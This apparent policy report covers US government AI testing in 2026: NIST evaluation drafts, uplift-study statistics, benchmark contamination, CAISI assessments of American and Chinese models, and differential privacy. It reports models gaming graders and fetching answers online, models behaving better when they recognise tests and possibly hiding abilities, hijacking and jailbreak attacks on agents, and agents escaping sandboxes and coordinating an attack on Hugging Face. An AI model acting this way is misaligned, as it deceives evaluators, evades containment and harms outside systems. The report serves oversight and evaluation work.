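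Automated benchmarks suit structured tasks whose answers a program can check. NIST considers them less useful when the result depends on human judgment or on people working with the model, so measuring uplift needs separate guidance.

| Document | Subject | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Management Framework (AI 100-1) | Managing the risks of any AI system | Final, January 2023; the 2025 action plan called for a revision |
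| AI 600-1 | Generative AI, including red-teaming | Final, July 2024 |
| AI 800-1 | Misuse of dual-use foundation models | Second draft, January 2025 |
| AI 800-2 | Automated benchmarks | First draft, January 2026 |
| AI 800-3 | Statistics for evaluations | Published February 2026 |
| AI 200-2 | Designing an evaluation around an organization's own aims | First draft, August 2026; comments closed 6 October |
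| SP 2400-801 | Uplift studies | First draft, 24 November 2026; comments open until 22 February 2027 |

AI 800-2 was still a draft in July 2026, when a best-practice document by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026) linked to the January text. NIST has also been working toward a formal standard for AI testing. NIST (2025) asked for comments on an outline by 12 September 2025, as part of a project to write preliminary drafts with the public before submitting them for standardization.

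### One evaluation from threat to report

NIST announced the newest of these drafts in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "SI" is the new federal term for AI. NIST (2026) has also used "uplift" for gains in workers' productivity, and the same kind of experiment can measure benefits and harms. The hypothetical study below follows the sequence in NIST's misuse and benchmark drafts.

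A developer suspects that its new model could help people with ordinary computer skills disrupt a small water utility. Its threat profile specifies the attackers' skills, the target and the damage they might do, because "the model could help hackers" would be too vague to test. The developer decides in advance to add safeguards if the model raises attackers' success rate by more than 15 percentage points.

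For the task, engineers build an isolated replica of a utility's network. Volunteers succeed if they take control of a simulated pump within two days. The replica has no security staff watching for intruders and the volunteers don't risk arrest, so their success rate won't match the rate in real attacks. The difference would be larger in a study of biological weapons, because volunteers could only do a harmless laboratory exercise that requires similar skills.

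The developer recruits 80 people with similar backgrounds and randomly assigns half to use the model and half to use a search engine. Random assignment makes it unlikely that all the best programmers end up in one group.

The conclusion can depend on which tools the comparison group may use. Suppose 25% of volunteers succeed with a search engine, 40% with an older public model and 45% with the new one. The new model adds 20 percentage points over the search engine, but only 5 over the older model, which attackers can already use. The 5-point figure is the better guide to whether holding back this one release would help. But if a developer with a 15-point limit always used that figure, it could release four models in a row that each added 5 points. Each would fall within the limit, even though the total increase would be 20 points. A careful study would include all three groups.

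To get the model's best performance, the testers switch off its safeguards, give it suitable tools and teach the volunteers to use it. An attacker with months to practice would learn these things anyway.

After two days, 10 of the 40 people with a search engine have succeeded (25%), and 18 of the 40 with the new model (45%). The measured uplift is 20 points. Its standard error is:

√(0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 40 + 0.45 × 0.55 ÷ 40) ≈ 0.104

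The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 20 points, on either side of the result. It therefore runs from about 0 to 40 points, which includes both a harmless model and a very dangerous one. Each fourfold increase in the number of volunteers halves the width of the interval:

| People per group | Successes with search engine | Successes with new model | 95% interval for uplift | Chance of ruling out zero if the true uplift is 20 points |
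|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 18 | About 0 to 40 points | About 48% |
| 160 | 40 | 72 | About 10 to 30 points | About 97% |
| 640 | 160 | 288 | About 15 to 25 points | Over 99% |

A study with 40 people per group would miss a real 20-point uplift about half the time, so "no significant uplift" in a study that small is weak evidence of safety. With 160 per group, the developer can be fairly sure the model helps attackers but still can't tell whether the uplift exceeds its 15-point limit.

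The developer therefore needs a rule for uncertain results. If it adds safeguards only when the whole interval is above 15 points, it can nearly always avoid them by running a small study. If it adds them whenever any part of the interval is above 15, a small study will usually trigger them, and the developer has a reason to pay for a larger one. The second rule is better for dangerous capabilities, although it will sometimes delay a harmless model.

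Volunteers can also distort the comparison by using tools they weren't assigned. If eight of the 40 volunteers in the search-engine group secretly use a chatbot as good as the one being tested, that group's expected success rate rises from 25% to 29%, and the measured uplift falls from 20 points to 16. During a long study, the developer may also replace the model before the results are ready, or free tools may improve.

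The final report should give the number and skills of the volunteers, how many dropped out, the model's exact version, tools and safeguards, and the 20-point estimate with its interval. It can fairly conclude that the model helped people with basic skills attack this replica, but not that the model raises the risk to every water utility by 20 points.

### Contaminated tests and wrong measurements

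Statistical intervals account for chance but not for a flawed test. Suppose a benchmark has 600 questions, and 120 of them, with answers, were in a model's training data. If the model gets those 120 and half of the rest right, its score is 60%, with a 95% interval of about 56% to 64%. Its real accuracy on new questions is 50%, well outside the interval. Adding more questions from the same source would narrow the interval without correcting the score.

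One defense is to keep the questions secret. NIST launched a program in July 2026 that tests models on data their developers can't see, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. The program started with models that handle both images and text, in quantum science, genomics and public-safety video. Scale AI and the government's testing center released a chemistry benchmark, DualChem, in October and also kept its 600 questions secret, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

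However, secrecy makes mistakes in the test harder to find. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by Princeton University researchers, reports grading errors in a widely used customer-service benchmark. An agent that was confident in a correct answer could lose credit because the answer key was wrong, and so appear overconfident. When the researchers used only tasks they had checked, nearly all the agents predicted their own success more accurately. Outsiders can't correct a hidden test this way, so its owner needs to pay independent specialists to check it.

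Even an uncontaminated benchmark may measure something other than the danger. NIST notes that people often claim a model is good at mathematical reasoning when the test only showed that it answers math problems accurately. Similarly, the question behind DualChem is how much a novice gains from a model, but the benchmark scores the models' own answers, of which the best models got about 67% right. A novice might be unable to carry out a correct answer in a laboratory, or might get enough from a partly wrong one. A volunteer study would show which is more common, but it would cost much more.

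Models can also cheat during a test. The government's testing center, then called CAISI, found models looking up solutions to cybersecurity exercises online. Others crashed a server instead of exploiting the particular flaw they were assigned, or added code that only satisfied the automatic checks. NIST distinguishes "solution contamination", in which the model obtains the answer, from "grader gaming", in which it exploits a weak scoring system.

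Cutting off the internet prevents many of these shortcuts, but real attackers have internet access, and a model without it may seem less dangerous than it is. Running the test both ways and reporting both scores would be better. NIST recommends putting clear rules in the instructions, fixing loopholes in the tasks, and having people read transcripts of what the model did, with help from AI tools. In the full write-up, NIST also encourages evaluators to share transcripts with outsiders, but suggests sharing solutions only on request, to keep them out of training data. These two recommendations conflict, because a transcript of a successful attempt often contains the solution.

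### Weak attempts and models that recognize a test

Poor instructions, like poor tools, can make a model seem less capable than it is. The Princeton researchers found that rewording a request without changing its meaning could make an agent fail. *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models*, from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, includes adjusting prompts, settings and scoring methods among the steps for measuring capabilities fairly.

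AI 800-2 lists comparability, cost control and getting the best performance among the aims of a test, and these can conflict. Giving every model the same instructions and budget makes the comparison fair, but may suit one model better than another. A buyer choosing between two chatbots may prefer equal conditions. Someone testing whether a model can break into a power company should spend more time on whichever methods work, because attackers will. A low score in such a test means little unless the report includes how much time and computing power the testers used and how many approaches they tried.

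A harder problem arises if the model can tell it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts and asked which came from evaluations. Given one transcript from a test and one from real use, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have rated the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group and 50% for guessing. Newer models are more capable in most respects, so they may well be better at this too.

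*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI models were less likely to break rules covertly when they were aware of being evaluated. A test that looks artificial can therefore make a model seem more trustworthy than it is. A model that recognizes a test could also score lower on a dangerous capability if it had a reason to hide the ability.

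Transcripts can show that a model suspects a test only if the model writes this down. Testers can also make the tasks more like real use. NIST (2025) combined model testing, red-teaming and field testing in a pilot program called ARIA. GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* explains that in field tests, people use a system in realistic scenarios. This works for a customer-service chatbot, but testers can't safely field-test an attack on a water utility. For the most dangerous abilities, they will have to rely on simulations that a capable model may recognize.

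### Testing agents

Most early guidance dealt with chatbots, which answer a question and stop. Agents carry out a series of actions, such as running programs, sending messages and changing files. NIST wrote AI 800-2 to cover agents as well, but the Princeton researchers argue that it relies too heavily on average accuracy. They tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs, with five attempts at each task.

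Suppose two agents each complete seven tasks out of ten on a single run. The first always fails the same three. The second has a 70% chance of completing any of the ten tasks, independently on each attempt. After five attempts, the first has still completed only seven tasks, but the second has probably completed all ten, since its chance of completing a given task at least once is 1 − 0.3⁵, or 99.8%. An attacker who can keep trying should prefer the second agent. A business that needs five correct results in a row would find that agent nearly useless, because the chance of that is 0.7⁵, or about 17%.

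The draft discusses the number of attempts mainly in terms of cost and uncertainty. The researchers want repeated runs to be a basic requirement, and they are right, at least for tests of dangerous capabilities, where one success may be enough to cause harm. They also found that accuracy rose steadily in models released between early 2024 and late 2025, while overall reliability improved only slightly. They call the findings preliminary, and newer models may be more reliable.

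An average also treats all failures alike. An agent that returns a file in the wrong format loses as many points as one that deletes a company's database. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* therefore asks NIST to recommend reporting the worst outcomes and how severe the failures were. The draft already describes measuring worst-case behavior as an emerging practice for high-stakes assessments.

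Testing an agent can cause harm if the agent gets out of the test environment, as OpenAI's agents did in the attack on Hugging Face. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026) describes ten voluntary practices that NIST and CISA released in October, with help from the NSA, for handling such incidents. They are for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. The agencies particularly had in mind unreleased models and models with reduced safeguards, which are the versions testers need to measure dangerous capabilities.

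## What government testing has found and who acts on it

By May 2026 the US government's testing center had completed more than 40 evaluations of AI models, but it has published detailed results for only a handful, mostly of Chinese models. The center usually shares what it finds in unreleased American models only with the developer and a few security agencies.

### Joint tests in 2024 and fixes in 2025

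OpenAI and Anthropic first agreed to government testing in August 2024, according to MeriTalk. That autumn the US AI Safety Institute, as the center was then called, and its British counterpart jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. The tests covered biology, cybersecurity and software development, and the institutes published their findings within weeks of each launch.

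OpenAI's o1 solved 45% of a set of 40 public cybersecurity exercises, compared with 35% for the best of the earlier models, a difference of four exercises that could easily be chance. The American testers tried publicly known jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) on Claude, and the jailbreaks worked in most cases. Both models are now far behind the frontier. The tests matter mainly as a precedent, because they led to public reports on American models that included an unflattering result.

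The best-documented fixes date from 2025. In September, OpenAI said CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which browses the web and carries out tasks for its user. The testers combined the flaws with a hijacking attack, in which hidden instructions take over an agent. An attacker could have used the combination to control the computer the agent was working on and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

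Anthropic reported the same month that American and British testers had attacked the filters that stop Claude from helping with weapons. One attack disguised harmful requests so well that Anthropic redesigned part of its safeguards instead of fixing only that flaw.

These are good examples of the "voluntary product improvements" that NIST expects from its agreements with developers. But both accounts come from the companies, which would have had little reason to publicize a warning they ignored. Fixing a flaw in a day is also much less disruptive than postponing a launch, and ChatGPT Agent was already on sale when the testers broke into it.

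### The evaluations of Chinese models

Trump's action plan directed CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models. CAISI has evaluated models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (which makes Kimi) and Z.ai (which makes GLM). All of them are open-weight, so CAISI can test them after release without the developers' permission.

| Model | Report | Main comparison models | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
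| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | 30 September 2025, 19 benchmarks | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Claude Opus 4 | The best American model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 12 December 2025, eight capability benchmarks | GPT-5, Opus 4, gpt-oss | Best Chinese model at its release, but behind on software and cyber tasks |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1 May 2026, nine capability benchmarks | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | About eight months behind the American frontier |
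| GLM-5.2 | 17 July 2026, nine capability benchmarks | Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | Level with an American model from December 2025 overall, and with one from February 2026 in cyber |
| Kimi K3 (with Britain) | 23 July 2026, one benchmark and one simulated network | Leading American models, GLM-5.2 | Reached step 17 of a 32-step attack on average, against 28.5 for the best American models |

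NIST's first DeepSeek report, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, found that agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those running on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and gave away login details. When testers used a common jailbreak, the same model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

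Commerce Secretary Lutnick used the report to announce that "American AI dominates". His framing is a reason to check the headline numbers against the scores, though it doesn't make the measurements wrong. On a benchmark of real software repairs, Opus 4 solved 66.7% of the tasks and DeepSeek V3.1 solved 54.8%, so Opus 4 solved 22% more tasks but led by only 12 percentage points. The gap was much wider in hacking, with GPT-5 scoring 73.5% and V3.1 scoring 40% on one set of cybersecurity exercises.

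The Kimi K2 report also seems a little harsher on the model than the results in its table justify. CAISI called the model only a modest improvement on V3.1, particularly in cybersecurity and mathematics. Kimi K2 did no better than V3.1 on one of the two cybersecurity benchmarks, but it scored 50.5% to V3.1's 36.7% on the other. It also beat every model in the comparison, including GPT-5, on one of the two mathematics benchmarks.

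### How the center measured an eight-month gap

For DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI borrowed a method from school testing. It treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question, and assumes that the chance of success depends only on the difference between the model's ability, θ, and the task's difficulty, δ:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

The center fits these values to all the results together, then rescales ability so that each 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, a 460-point gap that multiplies the odds by 10^(460 ÷ 400), or about 14. On a task that V4 Pro has an even chance of completing, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

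V4 Pro did much better in some subjects than in others. It scored 97% on one mathematics contest, close to GPT-5.5's 100%, but only 32% on a set of hard hacking exercises where GPT-5.5 scored 71%. CAISI had to estimate the 32% from a subset of the exercises. The cyber scores are a better guide to the risk of cyberattacks than the eight-month figure.

Still, this report is a strong argument for having a government tester. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to publish, V4 Pro looked about as capable as American models that were two months old. On CAISI's tests, it was about level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI had committed to its tests before seeing the results, and some were private, so DeepSeek could not have trained on those. CAISI also reported that V4 Pro was cheaper to run than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks, an awkward result for the administration.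 In 2025, CAISI had found an American model 35% cheaper than DeepSeek's best.

### Hacking ability in the summer of 2026

Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was better protected than the DeepSeek models of a year earlier. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the model refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, and none of the publicly available hijacking attacks worked on it. However, it refused none of the ten tasks that involved writing exploits without any stated criminal purpose. CAISI treated these safeguard results as a minimum for how easily people could misuse the model, since anyone who downloads it can remove the safeguards.

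The same report includes government scores for American models, but only for comparison with the Chinese one. On ExploitBench, which tests how far a model can get toward turning known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks, Claude Mythos Preview scored 57.2%, GPT-5.5 scored 40.7% and GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%. The developers' outer safeguards were off, but the models could still refuse requests as they had been trained to, so these scores may be somewhat too low.

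The American and British centers published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) a week after Moonshot released the model and four days before the company's target date for publishing the weights. They gave Kimi K3 access to a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to take over completely. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models did so in six and seven. One success in ten is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

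The testers concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. The simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had built in a way to complete the attack. On ExploitBench, the model never reached the most serious outcome, running arbitrary code on the target. The best American models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

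Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, narrowed the gap further. The company announced it on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The extra work seems to have achieved little. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that simple techniques got past the safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, although the US center also judged GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

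The center published that judgment on 17 September, about three weeks after the weights were released. That was too late to affect the release, though the report can still help defenders decide what to patch.

### Money, staff and directors

Congress gives the center $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of Britain's institute, according to ABC News. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, puts the center's fiscal 2026 funding at about $15 million because it also counts half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. IFP estimates that each technical specialist costs $350,000 a year, including overheads, so $15 million would pay for about 43 specialists and leave nothing for computing.

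IFP estimates that the center needs $26 million a year to do a minimal version of its work under the action plan and $84 million to do all of it. Monitoring the field and running evaluations alone would cost $13.7 million. IFP campaigns for a bigger center, so the $84 million may be too high, but the White House itself asked Congress for $27 million for 2027. It prepared that request before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 came out.

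The center relies on outside partners to do more with its budget, including METR, RAND, Carnegie Mellon University and the data company Scale AI. For the DualChem benchmark, Scale wrote the chemistry questions and tested about 30 models on them. Scale found that models often recognized a question as potentially dangerous and answered it anyway, FedScoop reported. Scale's policy chief said the government has to analyze such results and decide how to respond, which still takes government staff.

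The center's leadership has been unstable too. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months. This was apparently Chris Fall, whom MeriTalk described in early May as newly appointed. The head of NIST has been acting director since then. The center also changed its name that autumn, to its third in three years. Developers deciding whether to hand over an unreleased model might reasonably wonder who will be running the center when the results are ready.

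### The halt in reports and the link to the White House

In August 2026, Congress began asking why the center had suddenly stopped publishing reports on how safely AI systems performed. The center's list of publications on the NIST website has had no evaluation of an American model since August, but it does include the GLM-5.3 assessment from September, the incident-response practices from October and the draft on uplift studies from November. The Associated Press was therefore too sweeping when it wrote, in the November story that ABC News carried, that the center had stopped publishing its research.

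Two former officials told the Associated Press that a White House office had recently asked the center's staff to report to it informally. They spoke anonymously to protect people who still work there, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the center.

Critics fear that the White House will politicize the findings, or soften them to please an industry it has mostly trusted to police itself. Others think being closer to the president could bring the center prominence and perhaps money. The second view has some force, because the center can't order anyone to do anything, so its warnings matter only if someone powerful acts on them. In the spring, according to IFP, CISA still had no access to Mythos Preview weeks after Anthropic released it, even though CISA helps hospitals and utilities defend themselves. A center with influence in the White House might have gotten CISA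 access quickly.

The center was never fully independent, since it answers to the Commerce Secretary, a political appointee. An informal link makes this worse because it leaves no record of who requested changes to a report or blocked its release. The center could easily lose credibility outside the government as it gains influence inside it. A published rule on who may edit or withhold its findings would do a lot to protect its credibility without sacrificing that influence.

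### Agents that left their test environments

In July 2026, AI agents escaped their developers' test environments and reached other organizations' systems. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and independent security researchers all disclosed such cases within a few weeks. METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

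The incident-response practices that NIST and CISA released in October are voluntary. A binding rule on containment would have to cover developers' internal tests, because the July incidents happened during those tests. The security requirements in Order 14409 apply to models that a developer has already given to the government.

METR's findings suggest some requirements for the rule. Testers would have to isolate the agents from one another as well as from the internet, because blocking internet connections isn't enough if agents can pass messages to each other. Testers would also need to keep the scoring system out of the agents' reach, since the agents seem to have been trying to access it.

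It is harder to decide who is responsible when the government runs the test. For the GLM-5.2 report, CAISI ran the Chinese models on its own cloud servers but accessed the American ones through a cloud service. With the second setup, the model runs on one organization's computers while the commands it issues can run on another's, and each organization may assume the other is monitoring the agents. The rule should name the organization that must monitor them, give it the means to shut the model off, and require it to warn anyone whose systems an agent reaches.

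### Whether testing changes releases

Under the agreements in force in March 2026, the center shared its results confidentially with developers to help them improve their safeguards, according to NIST (2026). It also chaired the TRAINS Taskforce, which passes findings to agencies including the NSA, CISA and the Department of Energy. The developer decides whether to change the model. The agencies can prepare their own defenses, and the Commerce Department can use export controls in an extreme case.

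The fixes of 2025 show that voluntary testing can change a product. It is much less clear whether testing affects when a company releases a model, or whether it releases the model at all. The center has never published a finding that led a developer to delay or cancel a launch. The government got Anthropic to take two models offline and OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 in June 2026, but no published evaluation explains either decision.

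Two developers restricted releases on their own initiative. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities, and Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights. Both companies acted because of how good their models were at hacking. They didn't need a government test to judge that, though one might have confirmed it.

The missing information is mostly simple counts. Suppose the center found serious flaws in 20 of its first 40 evaluations. Voluntary testing would be working well if developers fixed 19 of those models before launch, and failing badly if they fixed only two and released the other 18 unchanged. The public record could look the same in both cases, because companies announce the fixes they are proud of and the center keeps its other findings confidential.

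Each year the center could publish how many models it tested before release, how many had serious flaws, and how many of those the developer fixed before launch. It wouldn't have to name a company or describe an attack. With only five or six major developers taking part, people would probably guess at some of the names, but that is a minor drawback compared with the benefit of knowing whether the system works.

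## How the rules use techniques that protect personal data

Testing can expose members of the public as well as companies. If the benefits office from the earlier examples trains its chatbot on 50,000 past claims, the chatbot may memorize some of them, and a stranger might get it to repeat a claimant's medical history. Testing creates a second risk because the most realistic test cases are real claims, which the testers will see.

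In January 2025 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, asked 12 experts about AI and privacy. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists 13 challenges they identified, including the difficulty of evaluating a model on sensitive information without exposing that information.

### What Order 14110 asked for

In section 3(z) of the 2023 order, the White House defined a privacy-enhancing technology (PET) as any technological means of reducing the privacy risks of data processing, whether software, hardware or a process. It named seven examples:

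| Technique | What it does |
|---|---|
| Secure multiparty computation | Several parties compute a joint result without showing each other their data |
| Homomorphic encryption | A computer works on encrypted data without decrypting it |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Someone proves a statement about data without revealing the data |
| Federated learning | Organizations train a shared model while each keeps its data on its own machines |
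| Secure enclaves | A protected part of a processor decrypts data only while working on it |
| Differential privacy | Random noise limits what a result reveals about any one person |
| Synthetic-data generation | A program invents records that resemble the real ones |

Homomorphic encryption hides claims from the company whose computers process them, but the decrypted answer may still reveal something about a claimant. Differential privacy limits that risk, but it doesn't hide the claims from whoever computes the answer.

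Section 9 of the order gave privacy work to three agencies. OMB had 180 days to ask the public how to improve privacy impact assessments, which analyze how a system collects, stores and shares personal information. It also had to review how agencies handle the personal data they buy, including from data brokers, except data used for national security. The National Science Foundation had 120 days to fund a research network on privacy-enhancing technologies, and 240 days to start working with agencies to find uses for them.

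NIST had a year to write guidelines that agencies could use to judge differential-privacy guarantees. Under section 4.1, it also had to help provide testbeds for AI models and privacy-enhancing technologies (PETs). In January 2025, NIST announced that it had launched a PETs Testbed (NIST, 2025).

### What differential privacy promises

Deleting names from a database often fails to hide the people in it. In 1997 Latanya Sweeney matched the gender, zip code and birth date in public voter records against medical records without names, and found the governor of Massachusetts's medical records. She later calculated that these three facts are enough to identify 87% of Americans. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near and Darais, 2023), the draft NIST published under section 9, uses her work to explain why agencies might want a stronger method.

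Differential privacy, which dates from 2006, is a mathematical definition that many different methods can satisfy. Take two datasets, D₁ and D₂, that are identical except for one person's data. A randomized procedure M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible results:

Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D₂) ∈ S] + δ

The same must hold with D₁ and D₂ swapped. In words, any result must be almost as likely without a person's data as with it.

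Epsilon (ε) sets how much the two probabilities can differ. If δ is zero, one can be at most 1.11 times the other at ε = 0.1, 2.72 times at ε = 1, and about 22,000 times at ε = 10. A snoop might think there is a 50% chance that a neighbor's claim is in the data. After seeing the result, the snoop can be at most 52.5% sure at ε = 0.1 and 73% sure at ε = 1, but could be more than 99.99% sure at ε = 10.

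Delta (δ) allows a small chance that the protection fails. A program that publishes the full record of one randomly chosen person from a database of a million people satisfies the definition with δ at one in a million. It would also pass at the common setting of one in 100,000, so δ should be far smaller than one divided by the number of people in the database. Near and Darais advise using, where possible, versions of the definition that rule out such a complete failure.

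The benefits office could use differential privacy to publish how many people in a county receive a disability payment. Adding or removing one person changes the count by at most 1, so the office can add random noise from a Laplace distribution with scale b = 1/ε. The probability density of this noise is proportional to e^(−|x|/b). Moving its center by 1 changes the density at any point by a factor of at most e^(1/b), or e^ε, which is the most the definition allows when δ is zero.

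The standard deviation of Laplace noise is √2 × b, so the typical error is:

- at ε = 1, √2 ÷ 1 ≈ 1.4 people
- at ε = 0.1, √2 ÷ 0.1 ≈ 14 people

Small groups lose the most accuracy, because an error of 14 hardly matters for a count of 632 but makes a count of eight useless. Near and Darais describe a Massachusetts census district where, at ε = 1, the margin of error for the smallest racial group was larger than the group itself.

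### What NIST tells an evaluator to check

The draft came out in December 2023, six weeks after Biden signed the order. NIST released the final version, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Special Publication 800-226; Near, Darais and Lefkovitz, 2025), on 6 March 2025 and said the changes made the language more precise. The final version keeps the draft's "pyramid", in which each part of a guarantee depends on the parts below it.

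Epsilon is at the top. Near and Darais write that a value of 1 or less gives strong protection in most cases. Many organizations have used values up to 20, but experiments show that values near 20 don't always protect people. Researchers still don't agree on how to choose the value.

An evaluator also has to check the unit of privacy, which is the difference between the two datasets in the definition. Near and Darais consider it in many ways more important than epsilon. If the office's guarantee covers only one conversation with the chatbot, it may do little for a claimant who has had 300 conversations about the same illness. To cover the whole person, the office could keep at most ten conversations from each claimant. But one claimant could then change a count of conversations by up to 10, so at ε = 1 the typical error would rise from 1.4 to 14.

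Privacy losses add up when an organization uses the same data repeatedly. Ten results released at ε = 0.1 each have a combined epsilon of at most 1, and a figure released weekly at that setting could bring the total to 5.2 in a year. An office that lets outsiders ask their own questions needs to set a limit on total epsilon and stop answering once the limit is reached.

The evaluator then asks who sees the data before noise is added. If the office collects exact records and adds noise to the total, claimants have to trust the office and its security. If all 10,000 claimants add Laplace noise to their own yes-or-no answers, they don't need to trust anyone, but the typical error in the total at ε = 1 is √10,000 × 1.41, or about 141 people.

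Programming errors can break a privacy guarantee even when the math behind it is correct. Computers store very large numbers with gaps between them, so a small amount of noise added to a huge total can disappear in rounding. An outsider might also write a query that runs slowly only if a particular person is in the database, and learn the answer from the delay. Near and Darais recommend well-tested software libraries over custom code.

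Adding noise to published figures, even with a perfect privacy guarantee, does not protect the original records from theft. And if the figures show that nearly everyone in a small town receives a certain payment, people can guess that a resident does too, whether or not that resident's data was included.

### Testing a model for leaked training data

A language model can leak personal data because neural networks often memorize parts of their training data. One test is to plant an invented claimant with a random nine-digit number in the training data, then try to get the trained model to produce the number. The chance of guessing it is one in a billion, so a correct answer is strong evidence of memorization. Testers should switch off any filter that blocks such numbers.

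A membership inference test checks whether an attacker can tell that a particular record was in the training data. Learning this can be harmful in itself if, for example, everyone in the data has the same disease. *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) describes differential privacy as a robust defense against this attack.

The same test can check a developer's privacy guarantee. Suppose the developer randomly chooses 1,000 of 2,000 claims for training. An attacker then flags 300 of the training claims and 50 of the others as training data, so the rate for the first group is six times the rate for the second. If the guarantee held with ε = 1 and a tiny δ, the expected rate for the first group could be at most about 2.72 times as high. A gap this large is very unlikely to be chance, so the guarantee is probably false, perhaps because of a programming error. As with other red-teaming,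 a failed attack would be much weaker evidence that the guarantee holds.

The attack's overall accuracy can be misleading. An attacker who correctly flags 20 claims as training data and labels the other 1,980 as unused is right 51% of the time. That is barely better than guessing, but it exposes 20 people with no false alarms. A good report would therefore give the number of people identified at a very low false-alarm rate.

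Developers can reduce leaks by adding noise during training. The most common method limits how much each example can change the model at each step, then adds noise to the combined change. Near and Darais wrote in 2023 that this usually lowered accuracy, sometimes significantly, and worked best with simple models and very large datasets. Google has since used differential privacy to train a language model, VaultGemma, so the technique is no longer limited to simple models.

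Better training still can't settle what the guarantee should protect when the data is text. If a claimant's letter describes her brother's illness, it is unclear whether the guarantee should cover that one letter, everything she wrote, or everything anyone wrote about him. *How to DP-fy ML* (2023), a practical guide to differential privacy, says that choosing between the technique, less formal protections and leak tests is ultimately a business or policy decision, and that sometimes none of them is enough.

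### What survived, and what later rules leave out

NIST finished its guidelines six weeks after Trump revoked the order that had requested them, and the final text still says it fulfills an assignment from that order. GAO reported that OMB, the National Science Foundation and the Commerce Department had all acted on their privacy tasks before the revocation. The E-Government Act of 2002 still requires agencies to complete a privacy impact assessment before they develop or buy technology that handles identifiable personal information.

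OMB replaced its main AI memoranda in April 2025. M-25-21, the new memorandum on agencies' use of AI, gave agencies until 29 December 2025 to revisit their privacy policies and update them where necessary. It also requires them to consider privacy in their impact assessments for "high-impact" uses. But GAO found no guidance in it on tools such as differential privacy, or on how to keep sensitive data from leaking during a test.

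That second gap matters because of how OMB tells agencies to test. An agency without access to a vendor's model can query the service and observe the answers, or give the vendor test data and get back the results. If the benefits office used real claims as test data, it would be giving them to the vendor. A companion memorandum, M-25-22, requires the vendor's contract to comply with privacy law, but OMB could also have told agencies to consider invented claims first.

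GAO compared OMB's guidance with ten of the experts' challenges and judged that the guidance fully addressed two and partly addressed the other eight. GAO recommended that OMB give examples of known privacy risks and share more information about protective tools, among other things. OMB did not comment.

Order 14409 doesn't mention privacy or privacy-enhancing technologies. The White House's confidentiality terms for government access to models mainly protect developers' secrets. The order's threshold concerns only cyber capabilities, so leaking thousands of medical records would not by itself bring a model under the order.

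Neither order requires a particular technique. Biden's came closer because, under it, agencies "shall" use available tools to protect privacy, but it included PETs only "where appropriate". NIST's guidelines help an agency evaluate a privacy guarantee but do not require it to have one.

### Encouragement or a requirement

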